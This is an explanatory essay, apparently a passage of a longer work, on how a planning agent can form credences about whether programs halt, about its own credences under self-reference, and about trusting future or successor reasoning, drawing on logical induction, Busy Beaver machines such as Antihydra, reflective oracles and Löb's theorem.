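Practical methods inspired by Solomonoff induction often predict well even though they consider only a few simple hypotheses. Garrabrant and colleagues propose simplifying logical induction in a similar way, using very fast traders, a narrow subject and standard approximate methods for finding the prices. They leave open the empirical question of whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns.

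## What credence should an agent give to the claim that its subroutine halts?

No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts, but an agent can still have good credences. For example, it could give "this program halts" a credence of 0 until the program halts, then switch to 1. This rule is eventually right about every program, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act while the program is still running, because it gives the same credence to a program that will halt in a second and one that will run forever.

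### Judging programs by their code

Language models can now judge fairly well from a program's code whether it will halt. *CWM* (2025) introduces a Meta language model for writing and analysing code and compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3 on this task. The researchers took C programs, labelled by whether they terminate, from a software verification competition and a database of termination problems. They used another model to translate the programs into Python and discarded any translation that no longer matched its label. When the two models could reason before answering, both got about 94% right on the first attempt, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult because the halting problem is undecidable.

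This test used only programs whose correct answers were already known, so it left out the hardest ones. The models could also have reached correct answers through bad reasoning. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) therefore sets a stricter task with programs from the same competition. It requires machine-checkable proofs and represents an endless run as a graph of program states and the transitions between them.

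An agent also shouldn't use a predictor's accuracy as its credence. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 routines that an agent runs halt, and a predictor is right about 94% of those that halt and 94% of those that don't. The predictor will answer "halts" for 893 that halt and 3 that don't, so the agent can be more than 99% sure of that answer. It will answer "never halts" for 47 that never halt and 57 that do, so after that answer the agent's credence that the routine halts should still be about 55%.

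### What a logical inductor learns about halting

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about halting, each for a list of programs and inputs. The list must be efficiently computable, but the programs on it may run for any length of time.

- If every program on the list halts, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth program halts approaches 1.
- If Peano arithmetic proves for each program on the list that it never halts, this credence approaches 0.
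- If no program on the list halts, even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, then for any computable function f, the credence on day n that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0.

An agent could have the property in the first theorem just by giving credence 1 to everything, or the property in the second by giving credence 0 to everything. Having both is much harder, because the agent must tell the two kinds of list apart, often long before it could run the programs.

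The third theorem follows from the earlier result about lists of provable claims, because running a program for f(n) steps proves that it has not halted by then. The function f can grow as fast as the Ackermann function or faster, as long as it is computable.

A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic shows why the third theorem mentions a time limit. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a page by people who study whether very small programs halt, lists a version built in 2026 as a 372-rule Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Since Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that this machine never halts, a logical inductor's credence that it will ever halt settles above 0. But its credence on day n that the machine will halt within Ack(n, n) steps approaches 0. Garrabrant and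 colleagues say that the inductor puts such machines in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that do halt after an extremely long time.

An agent with a deadline mostly needs to know whether its routine will halt in time, so this theorem is more relevant than a credence about halting eventually. But the three theorems, like logical induction's other guarantees about lists, don't limit the credence given on a particular day to a claim about a particular routine.

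The subroutine also belongs to many reference classes. Suppose 90% of the agent's planning searches halt, but only 20% of programs that have already run for an hour do. A logical inductor will eventually learn both patterns if they are regular enough, but this doesn't determine its current credence that a planning search that has already run for an hour will halt.

### Programs that have already run for a long time

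It seems natural to become more doubtful that a program will halt the longer it runs. Calude and Stay (2008) tried to make this precise in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*. For a random N-bit program and any positive integer k, they show how to compute a time T such that, if the program has not halted by T, the probability that it will ever halt is less than 1/2ᵏ.

This theorem assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. The bound is the total probability that the distribution gives to times from T onwards, so T depends heavily on the distribution. For k = 20, the bound is about one in a million. T is then 22 steps if a running time of t steps has probability 1/2ᵗ, but just over a million steps if it has probability 1/(t(t + 1)).

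Calude and Stay's example is close to the first of these distributions, since T only has to be larger than k by a fixed amount. An agent that used it would soon become almost certain that ordinary programs never halt, even though many of them would halt shortly afterward. An agent can use the theorem to work out what follows from its beliefs about running times, but the theorem doesn't justify those beliefs.

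Calude and Stay also prove a result that doesn't need this assumption. For each length N, they compute a threshold of 2^(2N + 2c + 1) + 1 steps, where c is a small constant that depends on the machine. If an N-bit program runs without halting for longer than both this threshold and 2^(2 + 5 × 2ᵏ) steps, then the density of times at which it can halt is less than 1/2ᵏ.

A program that halts also describes its own running time, because one can run it and count the steps. An N-bit program can therefore halt only at times that have a description of roughly N bits. Most numbers with many more than N binary digits have no description that short, which rules them out as halting times for the program.

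The rarity of possible halting times doesn't make halting improbable, since a program that halts does so at only one time, which can be one of the rare ones. The density of these times falls below 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, only after a program has run for a number of steps that is 1,542 digits long. Calude and Stay accept that nobody could carry out such runs for interesting conjectures. They also warn that the threshold depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the program testing a chosen conjecture is one bit long.

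### The longest runs of short programs

For programs of any given length, there is a time after which those still running will never halt. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the earliest such time for Turing machines with n rules that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of 0s.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that BB(5), the largest number of steps a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take from a blank tape before halting, is 47,176,870. The proof had to determine whether each of about 181 million essentially different machines halts, and about a quarter do. If an agent knew only that its subroutine was chosen at random from these machines, its credence that the subroutine halts should start at about 25%. If the subroutine was still running after 47,176,870 steps, the credence should drop to 0.

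No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because someone could use it to solve the halting problem. BB(n) eventually grows faster than any computable function. Garrabrant and colleagues' third theorem therefore requires f to be computable, because if f(n) were BB(n), a machine with n rules would halt within f(n) steps whenever it halts at all.

How long a machine has run is an unreliable guide to whether it will halt, even for machines with six rules. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys found one in June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. Here 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power 10¹⁰, 10↑↑4 means 10 to the power of that, and so on. The number is far too large to write out even as a tower of powers, but the machine's table of rules fits into 56 bits. Anyone who judged the machine only by how long it had run would have grown more confident in the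 false conclusion that it never halts. Researchers study such machines by proving rules that let them skip huge numbers of steps at once.

Whether a somewhat longer program halts can be as hard to settle as a famous conjecture. One machine with 25 rules halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a coherent agent that knows this must give the claim that the machine halts the same credence as the claim that the conjecture is false. James Randels outlined a machine in 1965 that would halt only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof showed that this machine never halts, which nobody could have learned by running it.

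### Antihydra

Mxdys also noticed, in June 2024, a six-rule machine that behaves like a series of coin tosses. Researchers named it Antihydra. Brubaker (2025), in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes the calculation that it carries out:

- Start with x = 8.
- If x is even, replace it with 3x/2. If x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2.
- Count how many even and odd values this rule has been applied to. Halt as soon as the odd count is more than twice the even count, and otherwise repeat the previous step.

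The values of x begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. A score starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even value and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the score ever reaches −1. After these nine values, the score is 12.

Neither formula seems to favour even or odd results, so suppose that each value is even or odd with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The score then goes up by 2 or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Let r be the probability that the score ever falls to one below its current level. With probability 1/2 it does so immediately. Otherwise it goes up by 2, and then has to fall by one level three times, which has probability r³. So

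r = 1/2 + r³/2

The solutions are 1, (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618, and a negative number. The score rises by half a point per step on average, so it might never come back down, and r must be 0.618. From a score of n, the score has to fall by one level n + 1 times to reach −1. The probability that the machine ever halts is therefore

P(n) = 0.618^(n + 1)

This is also the formula in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, which reports a simulation of 2³⁸ steps. (A step here means one new value of x, which takes the Turing machine many steps of its own.)

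| Steps simulated | Score | Probability of ever halting, if the values behave like coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.0019 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| about 275 billion | over 137 billion | less than 10^(−28,000,000,000) |

The mathematician John Conway coined "probviously" for claims that seem obvious on probabilistic grounds but that nobody can prove, such as "Antihydra never halts". BusyBeaverWiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved in November 2026. At the end of October, it was one of 608 unsolved six-rule machines, counting equivalent machines once, though AI had helped researchers settle many others. Nobody can determine BB(6) without settling whether Antihydra halts because, as bbchallenge points out, it might be the six-rule machine that runs longest before halting.

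### Doubting the coin tosses

An agent should be very confident that Antihydra never halts. The probability of halting is 10^(−28,000,000,000) if the values behave like coin tosses, but nobody has proved that they do, so the agent's credence in halting should be much higher than that.

A good argument supports the coin-toss model when the starting value is random. If we choose it at random from the whole numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, each possible sequence of k evens and odds comes from exactly one starting value, so the first k results are exactly like k fair coin tosses. But Antihydra starts from 8, which nobody chose at random. All 275 billion results follow from that one small number, and this argument doesn't show that they must look random.

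BusyBeaverWiki connects the gap to an old problem about powers of 3/2. Each value of x is K × (3/2)ⁿ rounded down, plus 1, where K is a constant and n is the number of steps. Mathematicians don't know how to prove that the fractional parts of such numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Kurt Mahler asked a closely related question that is also open.

Suppose an agent has a credence of one in a million that the values will at some point depart drastically from coin-toss behavior, and a credence of one in a thousand that Antihydra halts if they do. This possibility alone adds one in a billion to its credence that Antihydra halts. The probability of halting under the coin-toss model is so much smaller that the agent can ignore it. Simulating another trillion steps would make that probability much smaller still, but would lower the one in a billion only if it made the agent more confident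 in the model.

These two credences are only illustrations, but the agent has reason to keep them low. So far the even and odd counts have stayed very close to equal, as the model predicts. A modest bias toward odd values wouldn't make the machine halt either. If 60% of all later values were odd, the score would still rise on average, and the same calculation would give a probability below 10^(−11,000,000,000). For the machine to halt, odd values would have to make up more than two thirds of a very long stretch. That would be a much larger departure from the model than the failure of Cramér's model in short intervals.

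A logical inductor would also avoid the extreme figure if Antihydra never halts but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. "Antihydra halts" would then be an independent sentence, and the inductor's credence in it would settle at or above a lower bound, which is higher for sentences that a short program can print. bbchallenge gives a nine-line program for Antihydra, so this sentence is easy to write down. Nobody knows a useful value for the bound, but it stays the same however long the machine runs, while the coin-toss figure keeps shrinking towards 0.

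Coin-toss models can also seem to fail because researchers pay attention to unusual programs. Brubaker describes the five-rule machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. It repeatedly changes a number, and halts when the number leaves remainder 2 after division by 3. Under a coin-toss model, this should take about three checks on average, but it takes 15. The model gives a wait of at least that length a probability of (2/3)¹⁴, or about 1 in 290. This is weak evidence against the model, because the machine is famous only for running longer than millions of others. Researchers singled out Antihydra from many machines too, but there are fewer than 10¹⁷ possible tables of six rules. Selection from that many machines could not explain an event with a probability of 10^(−28,000,000,000).

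Doubt about a model matters much less when the model's probability is not close to 0 or 1. BusyBeaverWiki lists another six-rule machine with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of falling into a repeating pattern. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that this estimate rests on a bad model, and in that case would give 50% credence to the machine halting. Its overall credence is then 40.1% instead of 40%.

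An agent can also make some forecasts about Antihydra without any model. The score falls by at most 1 per step, so once it is above 137 billion, the machine cannot halt within the next 137 billion steps. An agent whose deadline comes before then can be certain that Antihydra will not halt in time, even without knowing whether it ever halts.

### The agent's own search

The planning agent should first try to determine from its routine's code whether the routine halts. If there were only finitely many candidate plans and each check had a time limit, the routine would certainly halt. But the routine's list of candidates is endless, so the agent may have to estimate how often a candidate will meet the requirements.

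If each candidate has the same small chance of success, independently of the others, the search will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the chances shrink quickly, as they do for primes among the Fermat numbers, their sum may be very small, in which case the search will probably run forever. The agent should also give some credence to a hidden obstacle, like the algebra that rules out every solution of a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers.

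Records of earlier searches can replace some of this guesswork. Suppose the agent has run 1,000 similar searches, each for up to an hour. Of these, 600 found a plan in the first minute, 200 in the next nine minutes and 50 in the rest of the hour. The other 150 had found nothing when the agent stopped them. If the current search is typical, the agent can use these numbers to update its credence as time passes.

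| Time the current search has run | Earlier searches still running at that point | How many of them succeeded within the hour | Credence that the current search will too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just started | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| 1 minute | 400 | 250 | 62.5% |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 50 | 25% |

The credence falls as the agent waits because the easy searches finish early, leaving a larger share of hard or hopeless ones. It wouldn't fall if every search had the same chance of succeeding in each minute, because a search that had already run for ten minutes would then be as likely to succeed in the next minute as one that had just started.

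The agent's records stop at one hour, so the 150 unfinished searches might all have succeeded a minute later or run forever. To form a credence that the current search will ever halt, the agent needs to study the code or, as Calude and Stay did, make an assumption about long running times. It doesn't need that credence if its deadline is within the hour, but how long it should wait also depends on what else it could do with the time.

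The records are a useful guide only if the current search resembles the earlier ones. The agent should rely on them less if it has just changed the routine or given it a much harder problem. They would not help at all in predicting a routine that read the agent's forecast and then did the opposite.

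## Can an agent have consistent credences about its own credences?

Suppose the planning agent keeps its credences in a file. A new routine reads the agent's credence that the routine will halt, and halts exactly when that credence is below 0.5. The agent has read the routine's code. If the agent stores a credence of 0.3, the routine halts. If it stores 0.7, or exactly 0.5, the routine runs forever. With any credence other than 0.5, the agent considers the wrong outcome more likely, and with 0.5 it considers both outcomes equally likely.

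Further calculation can't improve the forecast, because the forecast is one of the routine's inputs. A credence of x has a squared error of (1 − x)² if x is below one half and x² otherwise, so the error is never less than 0.25. At best, the agent does as well as someone who answers 0.5 without seeing the code. Yet once the agent has settled on a number, anyone who reads the file can immediately work out what the routine will do.

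Hiding the file doesn't solve the problem, because if a program produces the agent's credences, the routine can run its own copy of that program. People's credences can be just as easy to read. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half.

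### Coherence against self-knowledge

An agent that has read the code knows that the routine halts if and only if the agent's credence that it halts is below one half. If the agent is coherent, it is therefore as confident that the routine halts as it is that this credence is below one half. Suppose it also knows its own credences exactly. If its credence in halting is below one half, it is certain of that, so its credence in halting must be 1. If its credence in halting is one half or more, it is certain of that too, so its credence in halting must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so a coherent agent can't always know its own credences exactly.

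In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study which principles of self-knowledge are consistent with a theory of probability whose sentences can refer to their own probabilities. They prove that the theory becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that an agent who is certain of a claim is certain of being certain of it. The converse axiom, that an agent who is certain of being certain of a claim is certain of the claim, can be added consistently.

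Cieśliński and colleagues also reject a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered uncontroversial. Under this principle, an agent's credence in A, given that its credence in A is 0.3, must be 0.3. But the routine is certain to halt if the agent's credence that it halts is 0.3, so the conditional credence should be 1.

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that an agent in this position should give up coherence. Suppose it gives credence 0.5 to "the routine halts" and 1 to "the routine does not halt". The routine then runs forever, and the squared errors add up to 0.25, compared with 0.5 if the agent had a coherent credence of 0.5 in each claim. Joyce's argument for coherence doesn't apply, because it compares the accuracy of different credences while holding the facts fixed, and here the facts change with the credences.

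Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent claims. She thinks an agent should instead judge any new credences by the ones it already has. An agent that acted on the credences Caie proposes would also lose money. With the numbers above, it would pay $1.48 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays a dollar.

### Too close to call

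Arithmetic can express the same puzzle without a file. A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its credences. Gödel's technique for self-reference then gives, for each day n, a sentence Xₙ that is equivalent to "the credence in Xₙ on day n is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in Xₙ on day n approaches p as n grows.

Let p be 0.8. A ticket on Xₙ pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a ticket on such a day, wait for a proof of what the price had been, make at least 21 cents, and repeat. If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell tickets that never pay out. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so the price must converge to 80 cents.

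A trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so no trader can exploit the tiny remaining difference by buying just below 80 cents and selling at 80 cents or above. Traders could still profit if the price fell on one side of 80 cents too often. For example, if Xₙ were true on 95% of days, tickets at about 80 cents would be underpriced. The share of true sentences among the first n therefore keeps returning close to 80% as n grows, and no efficient rule can pick out days on which the price is biased.

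Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a question from a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10am tomorrow, your credence in this very claim will be below 80%. As you grew more confident that the claim was true, you would have more reason to doubt it, and doubting it would then give you reason to believe it again. Your credence would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't tell which result the scanner would show.

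The inductor still knows a good deal about its own credences. For an efficiently computable list of sentences Aₙ, choose a lower and an upper bound for each day, and a margin that shrinks to 0. (The bounds may also depend on the inductor's credences, in a continuous way.) The introspection theorem gives an error, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

- If the credence in Aₙ is inside the bounds by more than the margin, the inductor's credence that it is inside them is above 1 minus the error.
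- If the credence in Aₙ is outside the bounds by at least the margin, the inductor's credence that it is inside them is below the error.

With bounds of 0.7 and 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, the theorem covers credences of 0.75 and 0.65 but not 0.695, which is too close to a bound. The paradoxical sentences have the same problem with a bound of 0.8. The inductor becomes almost certain that its credence in Xₙ is between 0.79 and 0.81, but only about 80% sure that it is below 0.8.

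The two theorems also imply that, from some day onwards, the inductor's credence in Xₙ is within 1/2ⁿ of 0.8. If the credence were further away, the inductor would be nearly certain which side of 0.8 it was on, and its credence in Xₙ would then have to be near 0 or 1. As usual with logical induction, nobody can say in advance which day that will be.

### A principle that stops short of the endpoints

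Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner is computable but coherent only in the limit. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked how much information about itself a fully coherent assignment of credences could contain. They added a symbol P to a theory's language to stand for the credences in all sentences, including those that contain P. MIRI, the research institute that hosted the work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on its page *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The theorem shows that a language cannot define its own truth, but a language can still contain its own credences if a tiny error is allowed.

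Their reflection principle applies to every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why the principle runs in only one direction. Suppose it also required that a < P(A) < b whenever P assigns probability 1 to that statement, and let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then by the original principle P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", so the added requirement puts P(G) below 1, which is again a contradiction.

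Under the one-way principle, a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3" can have a consistent probability. If P(G) were below 0.3, the assignment would give probability 1 to "P(G) < 0.3", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(G) were above 0.3, the assignment would give probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.3", which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, also a contradiction. P(G) is therefore exactly 0.3. The assignment gives probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, describes the assignment as about 30% sure that P(G) is a tiny bit under 0.3 and 70% sure that it is a tiny bit over.

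This is possible because the structures with extra numbers, which let a coherent prior give some probability to an endless search ending, also contain numbers that differ from 0.3 by less than any ordinary fraction. The true value of P(G) is 0.3, but the assignment gives weight to some structures in which "P(G)" stands for a number just below 0.3.

To prove that a suitable assignment exists, Christiano and his co-authors start with any coherent assignment and list every statement of the form "a < P(A) < b" that is true of it. They then form the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. An assignment satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to the set constructed from it.

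Shizuo Kakutani's fixed point theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set of points rather than a single point. It guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set if, among other conditions, membership is preserved under limits and each set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The sets here are convex because if two assignments give probability 1 to every statement on a list, so does any weighted average of them.

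The condition on limits depends on the inequalities being strict. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches one in which P(A) is strictly between a and b. From some point on, P(A) is also strictly between a and b in every assignment in the sequence, so their lists all contain the statement that it is. Assignments certain of these lists are then certain of that statement, and so is any assignment that they approach. If the principle included the endpoints, the condition would fail, because P(A) could be above b throughout the sequence and equal b only in the limit. The limit's list would then contain the statement that P(A) is between a and b inclusive, but none of the earlier lists would.

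The theorem gives no method of finding the assignment, and none exists even in principle, since no program can calculate coherent credences about arithmetic to any desired accuracy. The assignment also cannot give probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences at once, since that would lead to a contradiction.

### Answering at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) allows an oracle to answer some questions randomly. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult on questions they may be unable to answer themselves. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt cannot in general predict programs that consult it, so the paper defines an oracle for programs that may toss coins and consult that same oracle.

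Each query names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that are sure to stop and output 0 or 1, a *reflective oracle* follows these rules:

- If the probability is above p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

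A program could ask an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.8, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would never output 1. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes 20% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

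Programs can also use the oracle to find another program's output probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how to do this by asking the oracle to compare the probability with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor built on such an oracle. The predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and other hypotheses can describe worlds that react to its forecasts.

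Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that no program can compute one, but that a program can approach one in the limit by revising its answers.

Reflective oracles can handle programs that contradict them, but they don't solve the halting problem, which limits their usefulness to the planning agent. Suppose the agent's search prints 1 if it finds a plan and otherwise runs forever. Under the definition Kusum uses, the oracle may divide any probability of never stopping between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way, so it could treat an endless search as certain to print 1.

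| Method | Answer to a claim that reacts at p | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | A credence that approaches p | Exact self-knowledge, and any guarantee by a particular day |
| Christiano and co-authors' reflection principle | A credence of exactly p | Exact self-knowledge, and computability |
| Reflective oracle | An output probability of exactly p | Fixed answers to every query, and computability |

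### Why continuity matters

An agent's credence that a contrary routine will halt is accurate if it equals the chance that the routine halts. For a routine with a threshold of 0.8, that chance is 1 if the credence is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. No credence is accurate, because the chance jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold without ever equaling the credence.

Suppose the routine reads the file through a noisy sensor, so that its chance of halting falls linearly from 1 at a credence of 0.75 to 0 at 0.85. The accurate credence x satisfies x = (0.85 − x)/0.1, so it is about 0.773. With a sensor a hundred times more precise, it is about 0.7997. Noise makes the chance of halting a continuous function of the credence. Its curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross the diagonal at some point, where the credence equals the chance of halting. An agent can likewise have an accurate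 credence about anything that reads its credences with some noise, as a physical instrument does.

In logical induction, the traders' continuous orders provide the slope. The reflection principle and the reflective oracle keep the jump but fill it with a vertical line, because at exactly p the principle allows any credence in "P(G) < p" and the oracle may answer yes with any probability. In both cases the line crosses the diagonal at p.

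### Acting on a sharp threshold

An agent's actions can't always vary continuously with its credences. It has to either keep waiting or use its rule of thumb, and a small change in its credences may change which it chooses. This is usually harmless, because both options look equally good to the agent at the point where its choice changes.

Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that chooses between two actions with a single query. They rate outcomes from 0 to 1 and write a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected ratings of the two actions. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If waiting has an expected rating of 0.6 and using the rule of thumb has 0.4, the probability is 0.6 and the agent waits. The agent can choose at random only if the expected ratings are equal, in which case both actions are equally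 good.

The reflection principle alone doesn't guarantee sensible choices. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* imagines a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless G is true, where G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1". P(G) is 0.1, so the gamble should be worth $9. But an agent that is already certain it will take the $5 can satisfy the principle and still expect G to be true if it gambled, in which case it takes the $5, as it predicted.

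The objection is strongest when something else has the sharp threshold. On any day, a logical inductor stores a definite fraction, and a contrary routine that reads every digit of it either halts or doesn't. Suppose the agent faces a long list of such routines, each with a threshold of one half. Each routine returns a plan worth $1 if it halts, while the rule of thumb is worth 40 cents. The agent's credences approach one half, and as the list goes on, the share of routines that halt repeatedly comes close to one half. At those points, waiting for all of them would earn an average of about 50 cents per routine, more than the rule of thumb.

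An opponent with enough computing power could recalculate the stored fractions and offer the agent only the routines that will never halt. The agent would wait every time and get nothing. Logical induction would not protect it, because it protects only against efficient traders. Campbell-Moore suggests that when a claim's truth depends on an agent's credence, the agent should not bet at the odds its credence implies. The planning agent can't refuse to choose, but if it suspects such an opponent, it can take the 40 cents, which do not depend on what it believes.

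## When can an agent trust reasoning it has not yet done?

When the planning agent leaves something to work out later, it relies on a conclusion it can't yet inspect. It does this when it starts a subroutine and commits in advance to whatever plan the subroutine returns. If it puts off a hard problem until tonight, when the processor will be free, it relies on tonight's answer being better than a guess made now. If it replaces its own code with a faster version, it relies on every decision the new version will make.

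If an agent worked out its later conclusions in advance, it would already have done the later reasoning, which would defeat the purpose. An agent has to think about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

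People sometimes have good abstract reasons of this kind. *Vingean reflection*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could expect moves that would help it win. The planning agent needs a similar reason to rely on its later reasoning, and it could look for one in a proof or a credence.

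### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent takes an action only if it has proved in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and tonight it will follow the same rule with more computing time. It wants to prove now that whatever it does tonight will be safe. It already knows that it will take an action tonight only after proving the action safe, so it seems to need only the further premise that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

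Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic can't supply this premise. Write □P for the claim that P has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

So the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in three steps:

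1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. If we add "not P" as an axiom, the enlarged system proves that P has no proof in Peano arithmetic.
2. If P has no proof in Peano arithmetic, then adding "not P" can't lead to a contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from "not P" is a way of proving P. The enlarged system can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "not P" does contradict the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which means that Peano arithmetic proves P.

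For any action it might take tonight, the agent can prove "if I prove tonight that this action is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that the action is safe. To approve tonight's decisions in general, it would therefore have to do tonight's work now. An agent that insisted on trusting every proof in its own system would also have to accept "if I prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By the same rule, it could then prove that 0 = 1, and therefore anything.

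Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 draft on self-modifying agents. It is no reason to think that tonight's proofs will be wrong. Most mathematicians are confident that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that all its theorems are true.

### Continue, quit or explode

In one simple game, the obstacle can make an agent choose badly. An endless line of agents take turns, and each has three options.

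| Choice of agent n | Payoff to agent n |
|---|---|
| Quit | 0 |
| Explode | −10 |
| Continue | 1/2ⁿ plus the payoff of agent n + 1 |

If every agent continues, the first one gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1. If the first continues and the second explodes, the first gets 1/2 − 10 = −9.5. The first agent should therefore continue if it can trust the others, and quit if it can't.

Each agent has a list of claims such as "continuing is worth at least 0.9", ordered from the highest value to the lowest. It makes the choice named in the first claim that Peano arithmetic proves. (Assume for simplicity that the agents can always tell whether a proof exists.)

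Suppose the second agent's list begins with "exploding is worth at least 1". This claim is false, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove the claim, and the agent moves on to the next one. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every claim, including this one, and the second agent would explode. To rule that out, the first agent would have to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which it can't do. It therefore can't prove that continuing is worth more than −9.5. When it reaches the claim that quitting is worth at least 0, it finds a proof and quits. It gets 0, but continuing would have earned it 1, because the second agent would not have exploded.

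A different list makes the same agents trust each other. Suppose the first claim on each agent's list is that continuing is worth at least 90% of what the agent would get if everyone continued forever. Let C be the claim that every agent continues. If Peano arithmetic proves C, it also proves each agent's first claim, so every agent continues and C is true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it also proves C, so every agent continues.

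The second result is fragile because it depends on the order of the lists. If the agents have to check even one claim about exploding before they reach the right claim about continuing, the trust breaks down again. Whether two agents with the same axioms and goals can rely on each other shouldn't depend on a detail like this.

Too much trust in its later selves can also keep an agent from acting. Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent that wants a button pressed, no matter when, might put off pressing it if it can prove that its later self will make sure it gets pressed. If each later self accepts the proofs of the one after it, each can postpone in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The planning agent's deadline protects it from this, since the last self before the deadline can't leave the job to a later one.

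### Chains of systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered letting each successor use a weaker system than its predecessor. Call Peano arithmetic system 0. System 1 has the same axioms and adds that whatever system 0 proves is true. This takes a separate axiom for each sentence P, stating that P holds if system 0 proves it, because arithmetic can't define truth in general. System 2 adds the same about system 1, and so on. An agent that uses system 10 can prove that a successor using system 9 will make safe decisions.

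After ten replacements, the successor uses plain Peano arithmetic and can't approve another agent like itself. Yudkowsky compared the strength of an agent's system to a telomere, the end of a chromosome, which shortens each time a cell divides. A designer can allow more replacements by starting with a higher number, but each successor can still prove less than the agent that built it, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

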